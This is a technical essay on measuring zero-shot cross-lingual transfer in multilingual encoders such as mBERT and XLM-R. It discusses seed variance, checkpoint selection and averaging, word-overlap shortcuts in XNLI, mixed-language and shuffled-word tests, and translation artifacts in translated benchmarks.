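A larger experiment also found that English development data is a poor guide for choosing a model. Chen and Ritter (2020), in *Model Selection for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, fine-tuned 240 copies of mBERT for each task, using 12 combinations of settings with 20 seeds each. On Spanish name tagging, F1 ranged from about 70 to 78 across a group of 60 models. On two other tasks, for which they plotted the full distribution of scores, the model chosen using English development data was only slightly better than average.

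Some of this weakness is unrelated to crossing languages. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 runs that fine-tuned the smaller English BERT to judge whether two English sentences mean the same thing. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores scored only 0.09 points above average on the English test set.

### Does a 2.5-point improvement survive?

Suppose a paper reports that a new training method beats an old one by 2.5 points on a target language, with one run of each. The usual significance test asks whether the choice of test items could explain the gap. For two models that are right about 55% of the time on XNLI's 5,010 test items, the standard error of the difference is

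$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.55 \times 0.45}{5010}} \approx 0.010$$

or 1.0 point. The gap is 2.5 standard errors, so the test calls it significant. But the test treats the two models as fixed, and a different seed would have produced different models.

The spread of the ten runs allows a rough correction. If scores follow a bell curve, the range of ten runs averages about 3.1 standard deviations, so the Thai range of 4.3 points implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 for one run. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 2.0. The table applies the same arithmetic to four tests, assuming that both methods vary as much as mBERT did.

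| Test | Standard deviation of one run | Chance that two runs of the *same* method differ by 2.5 points or more | Runs per method before a 2.5-point gap reaches two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Turkish | 0.5 | under 1% | 1 |
| XNLI, Thai | 1.4 | 21% | 3 |
| MLDoc, Japanese | 2.3 | 44% | 7 |
| MLDoc, French | 4.9 | 72% | 31 |

The improvement in Turkish remains after accounting for variation between runs. In Thai, one comparison in five would show a gap that large even without a new method, and in French we can learn almost nothing from a single pair of runs. Estimates from ten runs are crude, but the differences between the rows are much larger than the likely error.

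Published gains can disappear when a method is retested with several seeds. Several teams had reported that training mBERT to give translated words similar vectors improves transfer. *Do Explicit Alignments Robustly Improve Multilingual Encoders?* (Wu and Dredze, 2020) retested two such methods on four tasks with five seeds each. One of them had shown a gain on XNLI, but in the retest it scored 69.7% or 70.3%, depending on the parallel text used, against 70.1% for plain mBERT, which had a standard deviation of 0.8. Neither method was consistently better than plain mBERT. Switching to the larger XLM-R raised the XNLI score to 80.4%, a gain too large to be explained by variation between seeds.

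### Forgetting or chance?

Keung and colleagues believe that the declines in languages such as Turkish are a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier ability while learning a new task. mBERT would lose some of what it learned about other languages in pretraining because every fine-tuning example is in English. They didn't test this directly.

Variation between runs also appears when the language never changes, so it is not evidence of forgetting. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned English BERT 100 times on the English data that XNLI uses for training. The models' accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary development set, but ranged from 0% to 66.2% on an English test of whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" entails "the lawyer visited the doctor".

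A widening transfer gap isn't enough either, since the gap also grows when English improves faster than the other languages. Forgetting should leave more specific traces:

- Target-language accuracy falls as training continues, and still falls after averaging over many seeds, which would cancel out random swings.
- The model gets worse at filling gaps in target-language text, the task it learned in pretraining.
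- Protecting the pretrained weights from change restores target-language accuracy.
- Relearning the language takes longer than it would if the knowledge were still there.

The Turkish result partly meets the first condition. Noise alone would give about 50% agreement, so 35% suggests a systematic decline. But many pairs of checkpoints from the same few runs share the same drift, so they provide much weaker evidence than the same number of independent observations.

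Guo, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Performance Gap in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tried to reduce the gap between English and other languages by protecting pretrained weights during fine-tuning. In XLM-R, most of the gap opened in the first 20% of training. When they trained only the top layer and froze everything below it, the XNLI gap was still about 9 points, compared with about 13 after ordinary fine-tuning. Average accuracy fell from 74.7% to 60.5%, because one layer was too little to learn the task. Their most successful version froze one type of weight in the bottom four layers and raised accuracy from 74.7% to 75.2%. Forgetting in the lower layers can therefore explain only a modest part of the gap.

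Another explanation is that English data don't determine the solution. Wu, Van Durme and Dredze (2022), in *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer is Under-specified Optimization*, fine-tuned one model on English alone and another, from the same starting point, on English plus the target language. They then built models in between by mixing the two sets of weights:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{both}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{English}}$$

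As α rose from 0 to 1, English performance stayed level and target-language performance climbed smoothly and almost linearly. This held across four tasks and eight target languages, and also with Arabic as the source. Many sets of weights perform equally well on English but differently on the target language, and nothing in English training favors the ones that do better on the target language. Similarly, in the film-review example, English data did not constrain how the classifier responded to the language part of a vector.

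Under-specification explains well why runs differ and why English development scores don't reveal the differences, but it doesn't by itself explain why Turkish scores decline steadily as training goes on. It is compatible with forgetting, because English data would also do nothing to stop a model from losing what it knew. In English-only fine-tuning, though, forgetting has sometimes accompanied poor results without causing them. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, found that BERT runs that failed to learn their task had also become much worse at predicting masked words. They traced both problems to faulty optimisation early in training.

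A drop in performance need not mean that a model has lost knowledge. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) pretrained models on two languages and then trained them on English only. It distinguishes a fast change, in which a model stops using the other language, from a slower drift in its internal representations. Once the drift had set in, relearning French took almost as much training as it did for a model that had never seen French. The same relearning test on mBERT and Turkish would show whether a late checkpoint has lost its knowledge of Turkish or only stopped using it.

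### Choosing with target-language labels

Keung and colleagues recommend reporting an *oracle* score next to the zero-shot score. The model still trains only on English, but the researcher picks the checkpoint with a target-language development set. This removes the effect of an unlucky checkpoint choice and shows roughly the best score that English fine-tuning can reach. For Thai XNLI, the oracle score was 57.3%, two points above the best of the ten runs whose checkpoints were chosen with English data. For French, the oracle gave no improvement.

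The choice of checkpoint matters far more in languages the encoder has never trained on. Chen and Ritter tested name tagging in eight such languages, including Quechua and Guaraní. Using 100 labelled target-language sentences instead of English data to choose the model raised F1 by 7.1 points on average. In Māori it rose from 28.2 to 55.6. A low published score for such a language may therefore partly reflect a poor choice of checkpoint. But a small development set can also mislead. In German, the model chosen with 100 German sentences scored 66.7, while the one chosen with English data scored 69.9.

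A developer without target-language labels can't choose checkpoints the way an oracle score requires. The chosen checkpoint also usually differs by language, so no single model achieves all the scores in the row. A developer who does have labels should train on them. In *Free Lunch*, Schmidt, Vulić and Glavaš (2023) compared training on labels with using them to select a checkpoint for name tagging. Training on 100 examples per target language and keeping the last checkpoint gave an F1 of 78.9, while training on 50 and selecting with target-language labels gave 77.3. Wu and Dredze prefer the mean and spread over several seeds to an oracle score. The two measure different things, and the spread is more useful for comparing methods.

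Some methods select a model without target-language labels. Chen and Ritter trained a small network to predict which of two fine-tuned models will do better in a given language, from the vectors each model produces for unlabelled text. It recovered 4.7 of the 7.1 points in the eight low-resource languages. The method needs a set of fine-tuned models to learn from and labelled development sets in other languages (40 in this experiment).

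For text generation, *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?* (2023) proposes keeping the checkpoint whose vectors for parallel English and target-language sentences are least alike. This beat selecting checkpoints on English data in every language tested and came within about a point of the oracle for Spanish and German. A classifier would seem to need similar vectors instead. The difference is probably that a model that writes has to keep track of which language it is writing in. The method needs parallel text, which the strict definition of zero-shot forbids.

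### Averaging instead of choosing

The simplest remedy is not to choose. Schmidt, Vulić and Glavaš saved *k* checkpoints during a run and averaged them, weight by weight, into one model:

$$\bar{\theta} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\theta_j$$

The idea is that the quirks of individual checkpoints partly cancel out. The table gives their results for the base version of XLM-R, averaged over five seeds and many target languages, including some that XLM-R was not trained on.

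| Task | Last checkpoint | Best on English | Average of checkpoints | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 61.8 | 61.9 | 62.8 | 62.3 |
| Question answering | 54.2 | 54.8 | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| Names | 47.1 | 47.4 | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| Parts of speech | 68.1 | 68.1 | 68.0 | 68.8 |

Selecting a checkpoint on English data gained at most 0.6 points over keeping the last one. Averaging checkpoints did better on natural language inference and named entity recognition, but it did not improve part-of-speech tagging. It needs no extra training and no labelled validation data, even in English. It can lower scores when the training set is small, as in question answering, because the early checkpoints have barely learned the task.

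In *One For All & All For One* (2023), the same team fine-tuned the large XLM-R 63 times per task, using 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size with three seeds each. They repeatedly drew up to ten runs at random and compared picking the best on English with averaging them all. With ten runs, English selection gave an F1 of 39.9 on named-entity recognition, averaging gave 48.4 and the oracle gave 49.9. On natural language inference, the figures were 77.6, 78.3 and 78.4. For named-entity recognition, English selection did worse with ten runs than with one, which scored 41.1. Much of the large gain from averaging on that task may come from a change of subject matter, since the models trained on Wikipedia and many of the tests used news.

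One of the 63 runs beat all the others on XNLI by about a point, and it ranked third on English validation. If a team happened to get such a run and reported it, others would struggle to reproduce the result.

Averaging models from different runs fails if each run starts with its own random classifier, because the encoders adapt to unrelated targets. For natural language inference and question answering, the team therefore trained one model first, froze its classifier and reused it in every later run. A single natural language inference run took about 11.5 hours on one graphics processor, so ten take nearly five days. However, researchers who are already trying several settings have done most of that computation, and averaging two or three runs was enough to match or beat choosing a checkpoint on English data. The averaged model is no slower to use than a model from a single run.

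### Does the problem persist in large language models?

Generative models can also fail by answering in the wrong language. Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on English instructions and tested it in French, Portuguese and Russian. Whether transfer worked depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. At the highest of three rates, the models overfitted to English and mixed languages in their answers. At the lowest, they often missed the point of the request.

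The amount of data had a similar effect. Human raters scored the helpfulness of answers from 0 to 2. In English, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 English instructions scored 1.60, and one trained on 15,000 scored 1.77. In the other three languages, the scores were 0.94 and 1.35. Someone choosing by English ratings would have picked the better model but underestimated its advantage in the other languages. Chirkova and Nikoulina instead chose the learning rate using automatic checks in every language of whether the answer was in the language of the question, whether its words passed a spell-checker and whether it was relevant. These checks need translated prompts but no labelled answers.

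In more recent work, results still depend on the random seed and on when training stops. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned large language models on English tasks with five seeds. On one small inference task, the standard deviation in accuracy was more than four points (a variance of 18.2). *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) trained NLLB translation models further without reference translations. On Yoruba, the final checkpoint scored 3.43 points below the original model on a measure of overlap with human translations, while the best checkpoint scored 0.11 points above it. On Tibetan, training without early stopping left the model unable to translate.

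Machine-translating the English development set provides target-language labels for selection, but it can favour the wrong model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used maths problems to compare a model with versions of it fine-tuned for Greek. On machine-translated problems, one fine-tuned version scored 95.3% and the original scored 90.7%. On 250 human-translated problems, the original scored 95.6% and the fine-tuned version scored 93.6%. The fine-tuning data and the machine translations came from the same family of commercial models, so the fine-tuned versions had already adapted to that family's style of Greek. The problems themselves were new to the models, so a search for leaked test items would not have detected this bias.

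## Does a high score show that knowledge of language was transferred?

A zero-shot score, like the Greek model's score on machine-translated problems, can be high for the wrong reason. After fine-tuning on English, the base version of XLM-R labels 69.3% of XNLI's Hindi pairs correctly. The usual conclusion is that it learned to judge inference in English and can do so in Hindi because it knows Hindi. That follows only if a model must know a good deal of Hindi to score that high.

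### Shortcuts in the English training data

Inference datasets contain patterns that let a model predict the label without reasoning about meaning. The best known is word overlap. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, searched MNLI, the English dataset that supplies XNLI's training pairs, for pairs where every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. They found 2,158 entailments and only 261 pairs with another label. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could label them correctly with a second shortcut, treating an unmatched negation as a contradiction.

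The HANS test checks whether models judge entailment by rules based on word overlap. It has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and the rules give the wrong answer for half of them. English BERT labelled nearly all the pairs correctly where the rules gave the right answer, but scored far below the 50% expected from guessing where they didn't. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, BERT's accuracy was 0%.

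Pairs with complete overlap make up only about 0.6% of MNLI, so the strict rule can't add much to a score. Models fine-tuned on MNLI are more likely to predict entailment the more words the two sentences share, and this looser tendency matters more.

This tendency can carry over to a new language without any understanding of it. A reader who knows no Swahili can see that the hypothesis *Mtoto anacheza mpira* ("The child is playing ball") repeats most of the premise *Mtoto anacheza mpira uwanjani* ("The child is playing ball on the field") and correctly guess entailment. The same reader would also guess that *Mtoto anampenda mbwa* ("The child loves the dog") entails *Mbwa anampenda mtoto* ("The dog loves the child"), and would be wrong.

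An encoder can match tokens regardless of their meaning. If English fine-tuning teaches a model that many matches signal entailment, the rule applies immediately in every language, including those the model barely knows. Translation weakens this cue slightly because translating the premise and hypothesis separately can reduce their overlap, as Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) found in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*.

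### Premise in one language, hypothesis in another

Rajaee and Monz (2024), in *Analyzing the Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Language Models*, designed a test that removes most of the word overlap. XNLI has the same items in every language, so an Arabic premise can be paired with the Spanish version of its hypothesis without changing the label. The two sentences then share few words, and a model has to connect their meanings. They did the same with the sentence pairs in PAWS-X and the questions and passages in XQuAD.

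They fine-tuned mBERT, the base version of XLM-R, and InfoXLM on English data in the ordinary way, with three seeds each. Only InfoXLM had parallel text in its pretraining. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and F1 for question answering, averaged over all languages.

| Model | Input | XNLI | PAWS-X | XQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | one language | 65.7 | 81.4 | 64.4 |
| mBERT | two languages | 54.5 | 69.2 | 44.2 |
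| XLM-R | one language | 74.2 | 85.7 | 72.0 |
| XLM-R | two languages | 64.8 | 69.2 | 36.8 |
| InfoXLM | one language | 75.4 | 86.2 | 73.8 |
| InfoXLM | two languages | 70.3 | 78.0 | 64.5 |

Every score fell, and XLM-R lost nearly half its F1 on question answering, although it outperforms mBERT on the ordinary test. InfoXLM lost much less. It was trained on parallel text that always had English on one side, and most of its advantage came on language pairs that include English.

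The losses on XNLI are concentrated in one label. With two languages in the input, mBERT's accuracy on entailments fell from 61.3% to 22.3%, while its accuracy on the other two labels rose from 67.3% to 70.5%. A third of the items are entailments, so the change in the overall score should be about

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(22.3 - 61.3) + \tfrac{2}{3}(70.5 - 67.3) = -13.0 + 2.1 = -10.9$$

which is close to the 11.2 points that mBERT actually lost. Errors on entailments therefore account for the whole loss. XLM-R shows the same pattern more mildly, with entailments falling from 63.4% to 45.3% and the other labels from 79.7% to 75.4%.

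The overlap shortcut would produce this pattern. A model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment and their absence as a sign against it will reject entailments whose premise and hypothesis are in different languages. Rajaee and Monz also mention the possibility that the models treat a difference of language as a difference of meaning. The breakdown by label can't distinguish the two explanations, because both would make a model reject entailments.

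They conclude that what crosses between languages is mostly the biases of the English data, especially for low-resource languages. The average losses don't support the claim about low-resource languages, since mBERT loses 20.2 points on language pairs that include English and only 4.7 on those that include Swahili, where its score was lower to begin with. Its errors on the ordinary Swahili test are better evidence. mBERT labels 68.1% of the Swahili entailments correctly, more than in any other language except English, but only 41.4% of the other sentence pairs, compared with 83.9% in English. A model that knows few Swahili words but can tell when two sentences share some would make errors like these.

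The evidence for shortcuts in the other two tasks is weaker. On PAWS-X, mBERT's accuracy on true paraphrases fell from 81.4% to 45.7%, but nearly all PAWS-X pairs share most of their words, whether or not they are paraphrases, so overlap can't have predicted the label in training. Rajaee and Monz suggest that the bias may come from pretraining, or from shared sequences of two or three words. On XQuAD, they measured how far the question's words are from the answer in the passage. The distance was about twice as large for the 20% of questions that mBERT answered worst as for the 20% it answered best. Models may be matching shared words instead of understanding the passage, but questions that rephrase the passage are also harder for readers who do understand it.

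### Fine-tuning on shuffled words

Rajaee and Monz's second test changes the training data instead of the test items. They shuffled the words within every English training sentence, fine-tuned on the result, and tested on normal sentences. For question answering, they shuffled only the question. If a model normally learns much from the grammar of the English examples, it should do far worse after this training. The table gives averages over all languages, with one language per item.

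| Task | mBERT, normal training | mBERT, shuffled training | XLM-R, normal training | XLM-R, shuffled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.2 | 71.3 |
| XQuAD | 64.4 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 70.5 |
| PAWS-X | 81.4 | 55.4 | 85.7 | 55.1 |

Shuffled training lowered the models' scores on inference and question answering by at most three points. Mixed-language scores also barely changed. On XNLI, mBERT scored 52.4% after shuffled training and 54.5% after normal training.

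When the words in the training sentences were shuffled, paraphrase detection fell to what Rajaee and Monz describe as random performance. PAWS-X pairs often differ mainly in word order, as "the ferry from Lamu to Mombasa" differs from "the ferry from Mombasa to Lamu", so shuffling removes the information needed to tell paraphrases from non-paraphrases.

Rajaee and Monz take the small losses on the other two tasks as a sign that the tests aren't good enough to measure cross-lingual ability. This seems right, because a score on XNLI can't show that a model has transferred English grammar to Hindi if a model trained on scrambled English does almost as well. Their stronger conclusion, that the models transfer shallow patterns instead of linguistic knowledge, needs more support than the two experiments provide.

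### Is mixed-language input a fair test?

Mixed-language items are harder, but they are also rare in the models' training data. Neither pretraining nor fine-tuning on English required mBERT or XLM-R to relate a sentence in one language to a sentence in another. A model could handle both Arabic and Spanish well and still do badly on items that mix them.

Rajaee and Monz checked this by fine-tuning mBERT on mixed-language pairs, using 30 combinations of premise and hypothesis language. In 28 of them, accuracy rose on the combination used in training. With Spanish premises and English hypotheses, it rose from 72.9% to 79.3%, close to mBERT's 81.5% on English alone. So mBERT can relate the meanings of Spanish and English sentences when it has examples to learn from. But the improvement didn't generally carry over to other combinations. When the order was reversed, to English premises and Spanish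 hypotheses, accuracy fell from 68.9% to 48.4%, and the reversed order did worse than before in 25 of the 30 combinations. The average over all language pairs rose only from 55.3% to 56.0%.

Rajaee and Monz conclude that unfamiliar input doesn't explain the losses, but a fairer reading is that it explains some of them. mBERT has usable knowledge of both languages in a pair but lacks a general way of linking any two languages.

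Results from models pretrained on parallel text support the same conclusion. *MLQA* (2019), a question-answering benchmark in seven languages, pairs questions in one language with passages in another. Its best model, a version of XLM that had also trained on translated sentence pairs joined into one input, lost 8.2 points of F1 on average when the languages differed. On XQuAD, InfoXLM, which also trained on parallel text, lost 9.3 points, whereas XLM-R, which did not, lost 35.2. Because all three models learned the task from English SQuAD, they had the same opportunity to pick up its shortcuts, and the difference must come mainly from pretraining.

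A mixed-language test measures how well a model connects two languages in one input. But an application that receives Hindi questions about Hindi passages doesn't need that ability, and a low score on the mixed test doesn't mean the model reads Hindi badly.

### What shuffling leaves in place

The shuffled sentence "Empty left ferry the" is enough to suggest a conflict with a premise about forty passengers on board, but only to a reader who knows what "empty" and "passengers" mean. XNLI scores seem to depend on knowing what words mean, which is a kind of knowledge of language.

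Results from languages that XLM-R never trained on suggest that word overlap alone is worth only a few points. Overlap is as easy to detect in Māori as in Spanish, provided that translation preserves a similar amount of it. If overlap produced most of the score, XLM-R should do reasonably well in both. But XLM-R barely beats guessing in Māori, and it did little better on human translations into indigenous languages of the Americas. Most of the rest of the score seems to depend on having learned something about the language in pretraining.

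mBERT's accuracy on the English XNLI test also fell only slightly, from 81.5% to 77.9%, after training on sentences with shuffled words. A test that hardly depends on word order in English won't depend on it in Hindi, whatever has transferred. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) found the same weakness in *UnNatural Language Inference*, where they trained models on normal sentences and shuffled the words in the test items. The models mostly kept the labels they had given to the originals, in both English and Chinese and across older and recent kinds of network.

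For 98.7% of MNLI items, RoBERTa correctly labeled at least one of 100 shuffled versions. This figure needs careful interpretation, because a program that picked one of the three labels at random each time would almost always be right at least once in 100 attempts. The better evidence is that the models' predictions on shuffled items were far from random.

The pretrained encoders can use word order, so the insensitivity comes from XNLI, which rarely requires it. Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, hid one word in each of about 300 sentences per language and asked mBERT and XLM-R, without any fine-tuning, to restore it. Shuffling the sentences reduced accuracy by 91% to 98% in English, German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. In Spanish, XLM-R restored 33.8% of the words in normal sentences and 1.3% in shuffled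 ones.

PAWS-X does require word order, and the models transfer well on it. After fine-tuning on English, XLM-R scores 94.4% in English, 89.5% in French and 81.9% in Chinese. Rajaee and Monz treat PAWS-X as an example of a good dataset, but these scores also count against their general conclusion, since a model that had transferred only word-level patterns could not have reached them. The models may still use a shortcut, such as checking whether the shared words come in the same order, which requires less than understanding either sentence. All seven PAWS-X languages have plenty of text, so the results show nothing about transfer to Swahili.

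### Chinese tests built against shortcuts

Tests that separate knowledge of a language from the shortcuts give more direct evidence. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) built 17 such test sets for Chinese in *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned the large XLM-R on English pairs only and compared it with a Chinese RoBERTa fine-tuned on OCNLI, which has 50,000 inference pairs written in Chinese.

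One set is a Chinese version of HANS. Others replace one word in a sentence with a synonym, which should give an entailment, or an antonym, which should give a contradiction. Two more cover features of Chinese that English lacks. One pairs four-character idioms with hypotheses that interpret them figuratively or literally, and the other uses sentences that omit a subject or object that is clear from context. The table gives accuracy averaged over five seeds.

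| Test | XLM-R, trained on MNLI | XLM-R, trained on four English collections | Chinese RoBERTa, trained on OCNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HANS, overlap gives the right label | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Chinese HANS, overlap gives the wrong label | 53.9 | 57.8 | 60.9 |
| Synonyms | 99.2 | 97.6 | 73.7 |
| Antonyms | 65.8 | 80.4 | 71.8 |
| Idioms | 73.9 | 74.3 | 68.0 |
| Omitted subjects and objects | 86.4 | 87.4 | 80.7 |

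The shortcut is visible in the first two rows, where XLM-R is always right when overlap gives the correct label and wrong almost half the time when it doesn't. But the model trained on Chinese shows nearly the same pattern, and OCNLI has the same bias as MNLI, with entailments making up 79.5% of its high-overlap pairs. The shortcut comes from how people write inference data, and a model can learn it without cross-lingual transfer.

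The antonym row is hard to explain by shortcuts. Only one word differs between the sentences, so a model that relied on word overlap would call nearly every pair an entailment. But XLM-R called 80.4% of them contradictions, and it got 97.6% of the synonym pairs right. It had no Chinese training labels, so it must have learned the difference between synonyms and antonyms from unlabelled text and connected it with what it learned from English inference. The idiom results suggest the same.

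The second XLM-R model trained on 1.3 million English pairs, 26 times as many as the Chinese model had, and with MNLI alone XLM-R's antonym score was lower than RoBERTa's. Hu, Zhou and colleagues also chose their settings on Chinese development data, which strict zero-shot rules forbid. Neither reservation affects the main result, that considerable knowledge of Chinese contributes to the scores. But XLM-R saw a lot of Chinese text in pretraining, so the result may not hold for a language with a hundredth as much.

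Grammar may transfer less readily than word meaning. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) measures whether models that learned one language and then another carried over a preference for rules based on sentence structure. They did when the two languages shared vocabulary, but the effect almost disappeared when the languages shared none.

### Mixed languages in larger models

Later studies have tested much larger models on mixed-language input, and the losses are usually smaller than those Rajaee and Monz found. *Lost in the Mix* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced nouns in English test items with their Arabic, French, German or Chinese equivalents. It used three tests, including XNLI, and models with up to 72 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 70% to 66–67% on average. Inserting English words into text in other languages often helped. Mistral 7B, for example, rose from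 35% to 48% on Arabic items that contained some English words. Mixing languages therefore isn't harmful in itself, and its effect depends heavily on how well the model knows each language.

*Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) mixed English with other languages in difficult factual questions, producing 16 variants. Across 11 models, scores fell by about 11% of their value on average. The score of GPT-4.1, the strongest model, fell from 40.1 to 36.8.

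The study closest in design to Rajaee and Monz's is less informative. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference*, gave six models premises and hypotheses in different languages and found that accuracy didn't fall and sometimes rose. But most of the models were close to guessing even when both sentences were in the same language, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Llama 3 with eight billion parameters scored around 30% on a task with three equally common labels, and Gemma scored 17.0% in English. The best model, Fanar, scored 65.1% in English and between 41% and 67% on most mixed pairs.

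These experiments don't repeat the original one, because the models answered from a prompt without first being fine-tuned on English labels. They do suggest that not every multilingual model collapses on mixed question answering as XLM-R did. But models still seem somewhat insensitive to word order. In *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024), large language models picked the grammatical sentence in 71.6% of pairs that differed only in word order and 87.9% of other pairs. Humans also did worse on the word-order pairs, but their scores were closer, at 83.1% and 89.7%.

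### What a better test needs

Rajaee and Monz propose that every task should have a second baseline besides random guessing, such as a small network or a model trained on shuffled data. By that standard, XLM-R's average is 2.9 points above the baseline on XNLI and 30.6 points above it on PAWS-X, which shows that PAWS-X is the test that depends on sentence structure. As another control, *OCNLI* (2020) replaced every premise with the same meaningless word, so that a model could use only clues in the hypothesis.

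These controls all leave the meanings of at least some words intact. To measure how much of a Swahili score depends on knowing Swahili, a researcher could replace every word in the Swahili test with an invented one, always using the same substitute for the same word. This would preserve overlap but remove the words' meanings. If the model scored as well on the invented language as on Swahili, its Swahili score would not be evidence of transfer.

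Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, argue that a model can answer both French and English questions because it learned the same facts separately in each language, so testing one language at a time can't show that knowledge crossed between them. They therefore mixed languages within each item of a general-knowledge test, randomly translating the question and its four answer options into different languages. GPT-4's score fell from 81.8% to 68.6%.

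Their other variants show that such a test can easily create its own shortcut. The 15 models did worst when only the correct option was in another language, and better than on the all-English test when only one wrong option was. They tended to avoid whichever option was in a different language, so an option's language must not reveal whether it is correct. On XNLI, it would help to report each label separately, as Rajaee and Monz did, and to include models pretrained on parallel text, since their scores drop less, which indicates how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar input.

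Tests designed so that shortcuts fail are the most convincing, but they exist mainly for high-resource languages. Hu, Zhou and colleagues generated the 1,941 pairs of their Chinese HANS from 40 templates and a vocabulary of 263 words. A few linguists who speak Swahili or Hausa could build a test of that size.

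## Does a translated test still measure the same thing?

Like most target-language tests, XNLI consists of items translated from English, with the English labels copied over. Each Swahili label therefore records how crowd workers judged an English sentence pair. A Swahili score measures transfer only if the labels are still correct for the translations and the translated items are as hard as the originals.

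Conneau and colleagues had good reasons to translate. Translation avoids the variation that might arise if writers in 15 languages interpreted the instructions differently, and it let the team rely on crowd workers it already trusted. The drawback, as they acknowledge, is that XNLI cannot capture differences between cultures.

They also looked for labels that translation had made false. In one Chinese item, the English premise has someone standing and the hypothesis has them "upright", which is an entailment. The translator wrote "sitting upright", which makes it a contradiction. They judged such cases rare because they were hard to find. Two bilingual annotators also relabelled 100 English and 100 French examples, and recovered the original label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French. That is reassuring for French, though with samples of 100 the difference has a standard error of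 about five points. It is little evidence about Urdu or Swahili, for which experienced translators from English are harder to find.

### Translating the two sentences separately

Even a flawless translation can change how a model does on an item. In an invented example, the premise "The boss fired the driver on Monday" entails the hypothesis "The boss fired the driver", and all five words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. One Spanish translator might write *El jefe despidió al conductor el lunes* for the premise, and another *El patrón echó al chófer* for the hypothesis. Both translations are correct and the label still holds, but the sentences now share only *el* and *al*. A model that has learned to associate shared words with entailment is more likely to get the Spanish item wrong. A pattern that translation leaves in a text and that affects how models perform on it is called a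 translation artifact.

Artetxe and colleagues (2020) tested whether these artifacts affect XNLI scores. They machine-translated the English training pairs, also one sentence at a time, and fine-tuned the large XLM-R on the translations. The number of examples stayed the same, so extra data could not explain any gain. Averaged over five seeds and all 15 languages of the development set, accuracy was 81.0% after training on the original English and 83.4% after training on Finnish translations.

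Finnish is not an XNLI language, so the model's gain did not come from training on a test language. Training on English pairs that the researchers had machine-translated into Spanish and back gave 83.1%. Translating the training text evidently helped, whatever language it ended up in. This weakens the case for German as a source language, because round-trip English improved on original English by about as much as German did in Turc and colleagues' experiments.

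If the gain comes from matching translated tests, it should disappear on an untranslated test. No such inference test existed outside English, so Artetxe and colleagues made one. Spanish speakers wrote 2,490 hypotheses for premises from five Spanish websites, and professionals then translated the items into English. The table gives XLM-R's accuracy on this test and on the XNLI development set.

| Test | Trained on original English | Trained on machine-translated Finnish |
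|---|---|---|
| XNLI, original English | 90.5% | 90.4% |
| XNLI, translated into Spanish | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| New test, original Spanish | 81.0% | 81.1% |
| New test, translated into English | 77.5% | 78.3% |

Training on translations helped on the two translated tests and made no difference on the two original ones. Even training on machine-translated Spanish gave only 81.3% on the original Spanish items. Some of translate-train's lead on XNLI therefore probably comes from how the test was made. That can't explain the whole lead in languages an encoder handles poorly, such as Swahili for mBERT, where translated training data helped far more.

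The first column of the table contains an odder result. On the new test, a model fine-tuned on English did 3.5 points better in Spanish than in English. A rough calculation can separate the effect of language from that of translation. Let *L* be what the model loses by working in Spanish instead of English, and *T* what it loses when the items are translations. On XNLI the Spanish version has both disadvantages, while on the new test the English version is the translated one:

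$$L + T = 90.5 - 85.5 = 5.0$$

$$L - T = 77.5 - 81.0 = -3.5$$

Solving these gives *L* = 0.75 and *T* = 4.25. On this estimate, translation accounts for most of XLM-R's apparent loss in Spanish. The calculation assumes that translation causes the same loss in both directions and on both tests, which is doubtful because the new test is harder. But no plausible adjustment would make the language itself responsible for the whole gap.

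Artetxe and colleagues conclude that XNLI overestimates the transfer gap, and that moving from original to translated text can matter much more than moving between languages. The Spanish results fit both claims, but the averages support the second less well. On the development set, the average gap between English and the other 14 languages was 10.0 points after training on original English and 7.3 after training on Finnish translations, so matching the style of the test removed about a quarter of it. The remaining gap is largest for Swahili and Urdu, as one would expect if it came from gaps in what the model has learned.

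The errors are also consistent with the loss of shared words. XLM-R predicted entailment for 32.4% of the English items, close to the true share of one third, but for only 27.0% of the items in other languages. Adjusting the classifier's constant term so that it predicted each label at its true rate raised average accuracy from 81.0% to 82.4%. This correction requires knowing the true proportions of the labels.

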